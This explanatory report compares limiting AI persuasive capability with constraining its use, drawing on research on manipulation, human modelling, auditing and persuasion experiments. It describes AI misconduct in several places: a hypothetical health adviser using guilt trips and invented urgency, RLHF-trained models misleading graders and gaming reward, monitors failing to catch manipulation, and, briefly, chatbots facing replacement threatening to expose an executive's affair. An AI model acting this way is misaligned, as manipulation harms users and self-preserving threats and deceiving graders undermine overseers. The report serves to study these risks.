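# Limiting AI's persuasive capability or guaranteeing how it is used: two strategies against manipulation

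## What are the two strategies, and what are they meant to prevent?

AI manipulation is influence, by an AI system or a person using one, that works by bypassing someone's judgement instead of informing it. The concern is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that can explain a subject to someone, notice what they have misunderstood and answer their objections already has much of the skill needed to manipulate them. Developers can respond in two ways. They can make the system worse at persuading or understanding people, so that it can't manipulate anyone very well even if instructed to. Or they can leave those abilities alone and constrain how the system uses them, preferably with some reason to believe the constraint will hold.

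### An adviser and a smoker

Consider an AI health adviser in conversation with a man of 39 who smokes and isn't sure he wants to stop. (Such advisers exist. Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, tested three of them, including Sarah, the chatbot of the World Health Organization.)

He asks the adviser what quitting would do for him. WHO's *Tobacco* (2020) reports that people who quit at about 40 gain nine years of life expectancy compared with those who go on smoking. Oldfield, in *Quitting smoking at any age brings big health benefits, fast*, describes a study of 1.5 million adults in which people who quit before 40 could expect to live almost as long as people who never smoked. The adviser tells him both findings, adds that the study was observational (quitters may differ from other smokers in ways besides quitting),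 and says nothing more.

Then he says that he has tried twice on willpower alone and failed, so he must be unable to quit. The adviser now tries to change his mind. According to Cochrane's *How effective are medications and e-cigarettes for quitting smoking*, which pools 319 trials, about 6 in 100 people quit for six months or longer with no medicine or a placebo, and 12 to 16 in 100 quit with the drug varenicline. If the attempts are independent, 88 in 100 people would fail twice in a row at a 6% success rate, so his two failures are almost no evidence that he can't quit. The drug would also at least double his chances. He can look up these numbers, and he can still answer that a one-in-seven chance isn't worth the trouble.

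The same adviser could pursue the same goal through manipulation. After the man mentions his daughter, the adviser replies that she will remember him as the father who chose cigarettes over her. The adviser also tells him that his doubts are only the addiction talking and he should stop listening to them, and falsely claims that the clinic's last free place goes at midnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips among manipulative tactics, along with making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. The man may well quit after this, and quitting would be good for him, but the adviser would still have manipulated him.

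### Where the line runs

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes coercion. It defines two kinds of persuasive AI output, both likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which creates a false belief, is a form of manipulation.

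Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build on this for experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On their account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to scrutinise. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model, since there is no settled way to establish what one intends. The 2024 wording refers only to an output's likely effect on the person's reasoning, which an outsider can at least try to check.

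Persuasion is any use of communication to change what someone believes, wants or does. Rational persuasion does this by giving reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject, while manipulation does it by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason.

None of this depends on how much the person changes his mind. The varenicline argument might turn a firm no into a yes, and the line about the daughter might just make him close the window. Measuring only the strength of the effect therefore can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a model that changed every mind with accurate evidence would get the same alarming score as one that used threats.

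El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy whatever happens next, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. They give a practical reason for looking at the route persuasion takes: it leaves traces in the transcript, while outcomes depend on circumstances the adviser often can't see. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user and hurts another who is already underweight. Good reasons can also lead to bad results, as when someone accepts a sound case for a nutritious meal and feeds it to a child with an allergy nobody knew about. How strongly a manipulator persuades still affects how much damage they do, but it doesn't determine whether there was any manipulation.

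The line between persuasion and manipulation is blurry in places, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. Selective use of facts is even harder to classify. "Varenicline at least doubles your chances" and "at least 84 in 100 people who take it don't quit" both follow from the Cochrane figures, but an adviser that only ever offered one of them would be using true statements to keep the smoker from weighing the decision properly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often works covertly. Secrecy isn't a reliable test, though, because the target of a guilt trip may recognize it.

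*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a real counterpart of the health adviser. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt, written with clinicians, for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which clients find their own reasons to change and the counsellor avoids directing them. The prompt, reprinted in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), instructs the chatbot to ask permission before it starts to talk about planning. Among 106 smokers, average confidence in being able to quit rose from 2.8 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale a week later. There was no control group, and the researchers had selected mostly for low confidence, so some of that rise is probably drift back towards the average. The chatbot steers clients towards talking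 about change through what it asks about and what it reflects back, though it doesn't lecture them. That seems acceptable when the client has agreed to a conversation about smoking and can see where it is heading, but the same technique would be much harder to defend if it served an aim the client didn't know about.

### Could and does

Suppose one adviser could terrify almost any smoker into anything, and does so in one conversation out of a million. Suppose another tries a guilt trip in every conversation and nobody ever budges. The first has high persuasive capability, which is how far a system can shift beliefs or behaviour when it is trying to and has good prompting or training for it. The second has a high propensity to manipulate: it often makes the attempt in the conditions at hand. ("Trying" is shorthand for producing replies of that kind. It implies nothing about an inner life.)

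Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity as the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. They measured efficacy by comparing changes in belief and behaviour between people who talked with the model and people who read static cards. They call this "persuasive efficacy" because a change may be due as much to the good arguments in a conversation as to the manipulative ones. Efficacy in a test is evidence of capability, but only of the capability the test elicited. Propensity and efficacy did not vary together in their experiments, so the two concepts should be kept separate.

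A *capability limit* makes the system less able to persuade or model people, regardless of the system's or its operator's goals. A *use constraint* leaves that ability in place but restricts when or how the system uses it, so the constraint must reduce the system's propensity to manipulate, even under hostile instructions.

### Who is doing the manipulating?

The adviser could manipulate the smoker because somebody told it to. A cigarette company might run a "health adviser" with hidden instructions to encourage his doubts about quitting, or a campaigner might have the model write ten thousand personal letters to ex-smokers. This is misuse, and the person behind it will look for ways around any safeguard. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the Gemini experiments, treats the whole problem as misuse.

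This could also happen without anyone meaning harm. If the developer trains the adviser to get high ratings from users, or to keep them coming back, replies that flatter the smoker or leave him a little less sure that he can manage alone may score well, and training will then produce more of them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes the general pattern as a gap between a stated intent, such as helping, and a hidden one, such as selling more, retaining the user or steering him to an outcome. If a business wrote the hidden aim into the instructions, that is still misuse, even though the victim is the system's own user. But when the aim emerges from training without anyone choosing it, the model itself is steering its user, and there is nobody to catch or ban.

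Experiments can fall between these cases. Akbulut and colleagues sometimes told the model to use manipulative cues. At other times they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive, and it still used manipulative cues, but less often. They did not test the model as a tool for producing campaign material.

### Making the system less able

Where a measure can act depends on how a language model is trained. In pretraining, the developer has a neural network predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each guess, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the right answer more likely. The developer doesn't teach persuasion as a subject, but the text includes advertising copy, sermons, therapy manuals, love letters and quarrels, and the network gets better at predicting what people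 write next by learning how they think and react. That knowledge is the system's *human model*, and what it works out about one particular person is a *user model*. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good replies, and usually by reinforcement learning, in which people or other models grade its replies and the algorithm makes highly graded replies more likely.

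The earliest place to limit a model's persuasive capability is its training data. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, notes that a laboratory's choice of data may alter what its model produces. A developer could therefore leave out manuals on sales pressure, propaganda archives or, more drastically, much of the writing about human psychology. In the adviser's case, the developer would hope that it learns what tar does to lungs without learning how guilt affects fathers. This would be difficult because the adviser could also learn about guilt from novels and family forums.

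Unlearning is further training meant to remove a piece of knowledge or a skill from a finished model. A developer might train the adviser until it scores badly on a skill such as predicting which appeals will persuade which kinds of people, while checking that it keeps its medical knowledge. Low scores alone wouldn't show whether the adviser has lost the skill or just no longer displays it.

The crudest method restricts the model's inputs or outputs without changing its weights. The adviser might receive no name, no family details and no memory of earlier conversations, so that it has little from which to build a model of the user. Or it might only be able to select from replies that clinicians have written in advance. These restrictions are easy to inspect, but they apply only to the deployed service, so they have no effect when someone runs the underlying model without them.

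All these measures are appealing because a system with a real inability to manipulate the smoker couldn't do it on its own initiative or for someone misusing it. But the adviser also needs to know something about people to explain things to them.

### Leaving the ability and constraining its use

A developer can train rules into the model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a long document of values for its models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which calls for helpfulness without deceptive actions. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the text directly in training, to generate synthetic examples and to rank responses. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but that models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. An instruction at the time of use is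 cheaper than training but weaker. El-Sayed and colleagues think prompting a model to avoid manipulative techniques is worthwhile, but they see no principled reason to expect it to work reliably.

Another approach changes what training rewards. If the developer grades the adviser by whether smokers quit, then any reply that works earns reward, the one about the daughter included. The developer could instead have clinicians grade each reply for accuracy and relevance before any smoker reacts to it, and keep the smoker's later beliefs and behaviour out of the score altogether. Influence over him then earns nothing. (Influence over the clinicians still might, if graders favour replies that merely sound convincing.)

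Formal verification is the most ambitious option. Engineers state a property mathematically and prove that the system has it for every input in a defined range, instead of testing only some inputs.

Misuse and self-directed steering challenge these measures in different ways. A trained rule has to hold up when a person repeatedly rewords a request, and someone with the weights can try to train the rule away. Removing influence from the reward addresses the source of unprompted steering, but gives little protection once an operator writes a manipulative goal into the prompt.

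### How good is the guarantee?

A use constraint becomes a *guarantee* when it comes with a stated reason to believe it will hold. There are three grades of reason: statistical, structural and formal.

A statistical guarantee rests on sampling. If testers run $n$ independent conversations with the adviser and the true rate of manipulation per conversation is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, so 3,000 conversations without manipulation support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in a thousand. An adviser that holds a million conversations a month could still manipulate up to a thousand people a month. The bound also assumes that real conversations resemble the sampled ones, and a determined misuser will make sure they don't. The test also depends on recognising manipulation when it occurs. Ali and colleagues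 found that 98% of their chatbot's utterances met the standards of motivational interviewing, but meeting a counselling standard is not quite the same as not manipulating. The grader was again GPT-4o, though its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

A structural guarantee is based on how developers built or trained the system, for example that no part of the reward depended on what the smoker did next. It doesn't require anyone to have sampled the right conversations, but it can still fail through a channel that the designers overlooked, such as habits left over from pretraining. Some safeguards combine structural and statistical guarantees. Ali and colleagues put a "moderator", another copy of GPT-4o, between the counsellor and the client to check each utterance for potential harm, and the system rewrote any that failed. The structure ensures that every utterance passes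 through the moderator, but how often the moderator misses something is a statistical question.

A formal guarantee is a proof that holds without exception within its assumptions, but it covers only what was proved. For example, engineers could plausibly prove that a small program removes from the adviser's replies every date and clock time that isn't in the clinic's booking system. The program would stop the lie about midnight but let through "this is your last chance" and everything about the daughter.

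## Why would anyone want an AI that knows little about people?

A system without knowledge of how a father reacts to guilt can't choose a line about his daughter for its effect on him. It might still produce something hurtful by accident, but it couldn't do so deliberately, even if a cigarette company instructed it to.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the fullest case for AI that knows little about people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Most practical proposals for making AGI safe had it learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant thought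 this was itself dangerous, and they wanted more research on systems that never learn what people want. They offered their arguments as reasons for caution and didn't claim they were conclusive.

### Auditing a system that knows its auditor

Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its mass transit system. Engineers test the AGI on invented city data, then on stranger data, and each time it produces a sensible-looking design with metrics and arguments in its favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the city should build one of these designs depends partly on whether the AGI models people. If it models trains and streets but not planners, a design that looks good to the planners probably looks good because it is good. If it also models what planners approve of, its design may appeal to them more than it serves passengers.

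In an invented example, an auditor reviews 1,000 designs and approves those that look good. Of these designs, 50 are good and look good, and 950 are bad. If the system knows nothing about the auditor, perhaps 1% of the bad designs look good by chance, so the auditor approves about 60 designs, and 84% of them are good. If the system's knowledge of the auditor raises that 1% to 20%, the auditor approves 240 designs, of which 190 are bad and only 21% are good. The auditor is as careful as before and there are as many good designs, but approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

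The general rule is Bayes' theorem in the form of odds:

$$\text{odds of good after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{bad})}$$

The odds before the audit are 1 to 19. Approval multiplies them by 100 if the false-approval rate is 1%, but by only 5 if the rate is 20%. This calculation assumes that the approved designs are a random sample of those that look good. A system that searches for the design most likely to win approval could do worse, because it would tend to select designs that the auditor overrates.

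Knowledge of people might also improve the designs, since they are for human passengers. But with a false-approval rate of 20%, the system would have to produce about 513 good designs in 1,000, instead of 50, for 84% of approved designs to be good again. The audit argument doesn't rule out an improvement that large, but it shows that an approved design wouldn't deserve the same trust without it.

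Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam. The more a student studies past papers instead of the subject, the more the mark reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge. They concede that the audit isn't perfectly independent even when the system knows nothing about people. If engineers reject an odd design, adjust the system and run it again, they will tend to end up with a version whose faults they can't see. But this process selects for hidden faults only once per round of debugging, whereas a system that models its auditor can do so with every design it considers.

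Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They showed 35 readers the model's answers to questions about long passages, along with its arguments for them, and gave the readers three minutes to judge each answer. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the model barely became more accurate. When the reward was instead based on the public's preferences between chatbots, the share rose by a similar amount, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

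These figures seem to confirm the audit argument, but they may not be reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. When they made the setup of one experiment more realistic, the model stopped gaming its reward and its accuracy rose above 70%. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment doesn't demonstrate it and so can't supply a realistic value for the 20% above.

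The experiment couldn't have isolated the effect of knowing about people, because the models had already learned from human text before the extra training, and only the reward changed. Fooling an auditor takes some knowledge of the auditor and some pressure to use it, and a developer can try to remove either. A capability limit removes the knowledge, while having clinicians grade replies before any smoker sees them is meant to remove the pressure.

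### A small error away from manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A developer with a good theory of safe AGI may still implement it badly, so systems that differ from the intended one by a few mistakes should also be safe. Their toy example is a minus sign typed in place of a plus. With this bug, a system meant to solve as many puzzles as possible would avoid solving them, while a system meant to satisfy human preferences would try to frustrate them and would know in detail what they are.

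They apply this to manipulation in one sentence: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space means the set of possible systems, and two systems are close if a small error would turn one into the other. The health adviser shows why this is plausible. Suppose it drafts five replies, predicts how the smoker would react to each, and sends the one that it predicts will best help him understand his chances of quitting. If a bug or a hostile operator replaces "understand" with "comply", the adviser now sends the reply it predicts is most likely to make him do as it suggests. The drafting and the predictions, which were the hard parts to build, don't change. An adviser that couldn't predict his reactions could have the same bug, but it would have no good way to pursue the new aim.

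Security creates a related problem. If a system has an accurate picture of what people value and acts to protect it, an outsider can try to extort concessions from the system by threatening those things. (Kumar and Garrabrant have two further worries that bear less on manipulation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally, and it might behave like an agent inside the larger system, though they think the added risk of that is small.)

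The weakness of the design-space claim is that a system can be close to a manipulative one without being likely to become one. A lorry driver on a two-lane road is always a small turn of the wheel away from a head-on collision. People accept this risk because drivers almost never make that turn and a drifting lorry is easy to see. The risk from a system that models people likewise depends on how often it would slip into manipulating them and whether anyone would notice.

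### Could an overseer tell the difference?

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubted that avoiding them was a promising approach. The transcript came out in August. Garrabrant still thought that a system that models people might slide into manipulating them, but he now worried more that an overseer might not notice. He suggested that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to look inside a system and distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people in order to manipulate them from one that thinks about them for a legitimate purpose.

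If he is right, the rule should forbid all thinking about people, not just manipulation. Such a rule would forbid a great deal that is harmless, but it would be easier to enforce, just as it is easier for an exam invigilator to ban phones than to allow them and check every screen for cheating. This argument seems better than the one from bugs, because it doesn't need any estimate of how often systems go wrong.

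Shah agreed that oversight gets harder when the permitted behaviour resembles manipulation, but he was more optimistic that overseers could manage it. He also questioned how much control developers have over the amount of human modelling a system does, which he thought depends mainly on the task and much less on where the training feedback comes from. A system that people train to do physics might learn little about them, while a system that sells things will learn about customers however it is trained.

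Garrabrant replied that feedback can carry a lot of information about people too, particularly when they judge the system's reasoning as well as its answers. Shah agreed, and said afterwards that his original claim was stronger than he could defend. He guessed, using numbers he admitted making up, that overseeing the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, and a sales system about 1% more than it would have anyway.

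Human oversight of an AI's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a system that is going wrong, but it also teaches the system about its overseers. A developer who wants to keep the system ignorant of people therefore has to give up much of that oversight. The system must then find its own way of reasoning, through something like an evolutionary search, and Garrabrant granted that the result might be alien and hard to understand. The developer exchanges a risk of manipulation for a risk of reasoning that nobody can follow. Garrabrant thought these risks differed in kind and wasn't confident which was worse.

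Garrabrant and Shah both expected that a plan built around an AGI confined to science would probably fail. They also agreed that tasks differ in how much knowledge of people they require, and that a system working on physics may well be easier to keep safe than one working on people. Shah thought it worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that some scientific work is already done this way. The two disagreed about where to put research effort. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan, so he wanted people to explore the neglected one. Shah put the odds of success through human oversight at more than a hundred times those of the alternative, and would not have devoted resources to it. He also expected the protection from keeping an AI ignorant of people to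 fade at very high levels of ability, when a system with its own goals would have reason to study people and could do so quickly.

### How would a developer keep people out?

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even their transit example is hard to state without describing how passengers behave, since a transit system exists to serve them. Even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. Describing a task precisely enough to leave people out is also difficult. Written objectives usually omit something that matters, which is why researchers turned to learning from human preferences. A system might also need to copy parts of human thinking to perform well. And even if a system that knew nothing about people proved theorems brilliantly, it isn't obvious how anyone would use the theorems to make the future go better.

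*Behaviorist genie*, an entry by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sketches what a solution would have to look like. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks on command. A behaviourist genie may use only an approved set of simple models of minds, much as behaviourist psychologists avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads. In the transit case, it might be allowed to assume that passengers crowd around the nearest door, but not to work out that a particular official will sign the plans if she thinks her rival opposes them. It could still understand materials and machines in any depth.

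Enforcing this would be very hard, because the developer would need a way to recognise whenever the system models a human being or anything people have affected, which includes most of the Earth's surface. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the system may think about it. Yudkowsky notes that this becomes impractical if the system opens a new human-related subject every second, which would require 86,400 approvals a day. He also lists losing cognitive science as a severe drawback, because that would rule out several obvious approaches to making AI safe.

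Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training language models on human feedback, wrote in a comment on the entry that he would find it shocking if developers accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the loss would make the system much safer. If a system is under control until it starts to think about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up in some other way. This is a strong objection to relying on a capability limit alone. It is weaker against using a limit to reduce the damage while looking for the fault, or to guard against misuse, where the system may have no fault at all.

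In 2021 Christiano considered a narrower reason to keep an AI ignorant about people. A developer who trains a system to answer questions hopes it will learn to report what it knows. But it could score just as well by learning to predict what a human grader would say, even when the grader is mistaken. If the system knew very little about people, predicting the grader would be harder, and honest reporting might be easier to learn. He decided against relying on this. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and the training questions and their approved answers reveal more. The scheme would also depend on keeping a fixed set of facts secret from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He preferred methods that would succeed even if the system understood both people and its own training, which in this report's terms means a use constraint that doesn't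 depend on a capability limit.

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, has proposed a version of this idea for today's chatbots. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), an essay for the magazine *Noema*, he wants lawmakers to keep research in behavioural economics and neuroscience out of training data. His list includes work on framing, loss aversion, anchoring (the influence of the first number someone hears on their later estimates), and how time pressure and rewards affect decisions. He calls such exclusions "datarails", a counterpart to the guardrails that restrict what a model may produce.

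Skladany's best argument is that training data is easier to check than guardrails or outputs. Developers can't anticipate every trick that users will try on a guardrail, and subtle manipulation is hard to recognise in a model's output, especially when it builds up over many conversations. A training set doesn't change while someone inspects it. Regulators could demand documentation, examine a random sample of the data, and pay outside hackers to try to extract forbidden material from the finished model. Skladany concedes that a model might discover people's weaknesses from the way they talk to each other, but he doesn't think this excuses developers from trying.

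The knowledge of manipulation that would remain in ordinary writing seems a more serious problem than Skladany allows. Shopkeepers invented urgency and quoted high opening prices long before economists studied these tactics, and their advertisements would remain in the data. The essay opens with a simulation by Anthropic in which chatbots that learned they would be replaced often threatened to expose an executive's affair. Knowing that a married man may fear exposure doesn't require a paper on loss aversion. To remove that knowledge, a developer would have to remove novels, gossip and most of the news, and whether such filtering works technically is a separate question. The proposed exclusion would also remove material that a chatbot could use to warn someone about a sales trick. Skladany would allow exceptions for some medical and public health research and for specialised educational tools,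 which would sit behind a firewall. It isn't clear that a health adviser for the general public would qualify for either exception.

### What is left when the model has read everything

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They also thought that a developer should decide early whether to use human models, and then use them either very well or not at all. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have already made that decision by training on human text, so nobody can argue that their systems are safe because they know nothing about people.

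The audit argument still holds, but its practical lesson changes. If the auditor can't have an ignorant system, the next best thing is a check that doesn't share the auditor's weaknesses. Of the 950 bad designs, 190 fool the first auditor. If a second auditor is fooled equally often but independently of the first, about 38 bad designs get past both, and 57% of the designs that pass are good. If the same 190 fool both auditors, that figure stays at 21%. Two planners with the same training may be fooled by mostly the same designs. A simulation of passenger journeys is a better second check because a persuasive justification has no effect on it.

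Such checks are much easier to find for transit than for conversation. A clinic can compare the adviser's statistics about varenicline with the published trials, but no instrument measures whether a reply manipulated the smoker. People have to judge that, or models that learned from people's writing. It is worth checking an automated grader against human annotators, as Ali and colleagues did, but those annotators are auditors whose approval a system with a good model of people could learn to win.

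Developers can still withhold information about individuals from a language model. The model learns from its training that parents feel guilt, but it has no information about the smoker's daughter until somebody provides it. Restricting the model's inputs is a much weaker protection than the one Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, though, since the smoker may mention his daughter himself. Shah's point about tasks also still holds. A program that predicts protein shapes doesn't need information about anyone's family, so its developer loses nothing by leaving it out, although it is unclear how long such narrow systems will remain a real alternative.

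Garrabrant wanted to rule out all thinking about people because he believed that overseers would never manage to make a finer distinction. This is a problem for a conversational adviser, which has to work out what the smoker has misunderstood before it can explain anything to him. A monitor that flagged every thought about his state of mind would go off in every useful conversation.

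## Can the skill of persuading be separated from the skill of explaining?

If persuasion were a separate skill, a developer could remove it from the health adviser without making the adviser worse at explaining varenicline. But if persuading and explaining rely on the same skills, damaging one will damage the other. This overlap is called *entanglement*, and the greater it is, the more a limit on persuasive capability will also weaken useful skills such as explaining.

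Whether the two skills can be separated depends partly on what makes language models persuasive. If they rely on flattery, or on finding each person's weak spot, a developer could remove those abilities without making the models worse at honest explanation. If they persuade mostly by telling people relevant things, there may be little a developer could remove without also making them worse at explaining.

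### Expert persuaders against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people who are unusually good at changing minds. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and the researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

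The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and world championship debaters. The third experiment brought in 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could research their issues in advance and competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information.

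AI was more persuasive than every group. In the first two experiments, it moved people 13.9 points further than the control conversation did, while debaters moved them 6.0 points less than AI and canvassers 5.9 points less. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the same AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still moved people 4.1 points less than AI did.

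The AI's messages were normally 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to send 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly 55 words and 92 seconds per message, it persuaded people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI did and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

The obvious explanation is that short messages hold fewer facts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the length cap and about 12 with it. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Adjusting for the number of claims left no reliable difference between AI and people. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

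This is good evidence but not proof. The cap changed length and speed together, and a quick, thorough partner may differ from a slow, brief one in ways a count of claims doesn't capture. Thirteen group averages also don't rule out other explanations. Still, it is hard to see what else would explain why hours of practice and coaching helped the debaters so little.

The cap is also a crude capability limit, applied to a service's output, so the experiment gives some idea of what such limits sacrifice. People who talked with the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 in each case. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7 points. The cap brought the AI down to human level, but it most reduced ratings of the part of the conversation that resembled teaching. These ratings are impressions rather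 than test results, and someone who has just changed their mind may rate everything about the conversation more generously.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was told to use concrete facts to explain what a donation achieves. It raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

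Facts may matter less for action than for opinion, though. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work, conversations dense with information had been less effective at moving people to political action. In the donation experiment, participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including anticipated regret and pressure to escalate a commitment. Those ratings may reflect a general sense of having been convinced, but because of them the experiment can't show that facts alone persuaded people to donate.

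Five to ten months later, people who had talked with the AI were still 1.9 points closer to its position, compared with 12.9 points for the same group immediately after the conversation. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating.

### How more facts became less accurate facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found the connection between facts and persuasion in a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political stances with one of 19 language models. They randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasive strategies, then used other models and professional fact-checkers to count and check 466,769 claims.

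The most persuasive strategy was to offer facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that depend more on psychology did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, even when the researchers trained models on participants' attitudes and demographic details.

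Post-training made a bigger difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. One method closely resembles the corrupted adviser that drafts five replies and sends the one most likely to make the smoker comply. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. Two freely available models scored 7.3 points without this method and gained 2.3 points with it. With it, the smaller one, which has 8 billion weights, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

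In the freely available models, the predictor favoured replies with more claims, though it was built only to forecast changes of opinion and might have favoured flattery or guilt. It also caused a 2.2-percentage-point drop in the share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate.

Elsewhere the loss of accuracy was much larger. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the two versions differ only in their post-training. OpenAI's methods aren't public, and these changes could have happened without anyone trying to make the model more persuasive.

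The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, the number of false claims wasn't associated with persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the study, says that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. A likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to keep producing arguments uses up the good ones first.

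### Elections and conspiracy theories

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in elections, a harder test than British policy debates, where few people have strong feelings about every issue. Around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the study randomly assigned people to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted preferences more than television-style advertisements typically do. The models mostly used relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, and models instructed not to use facts persuaded far less.

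That last comparison matters because it removes facts but leaves a model's other rhetorical skills in place. If the model had persuaded people mainly through those other skills, removing the facts would have made little difference. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and people who don't know this may respond differently to other techniques.

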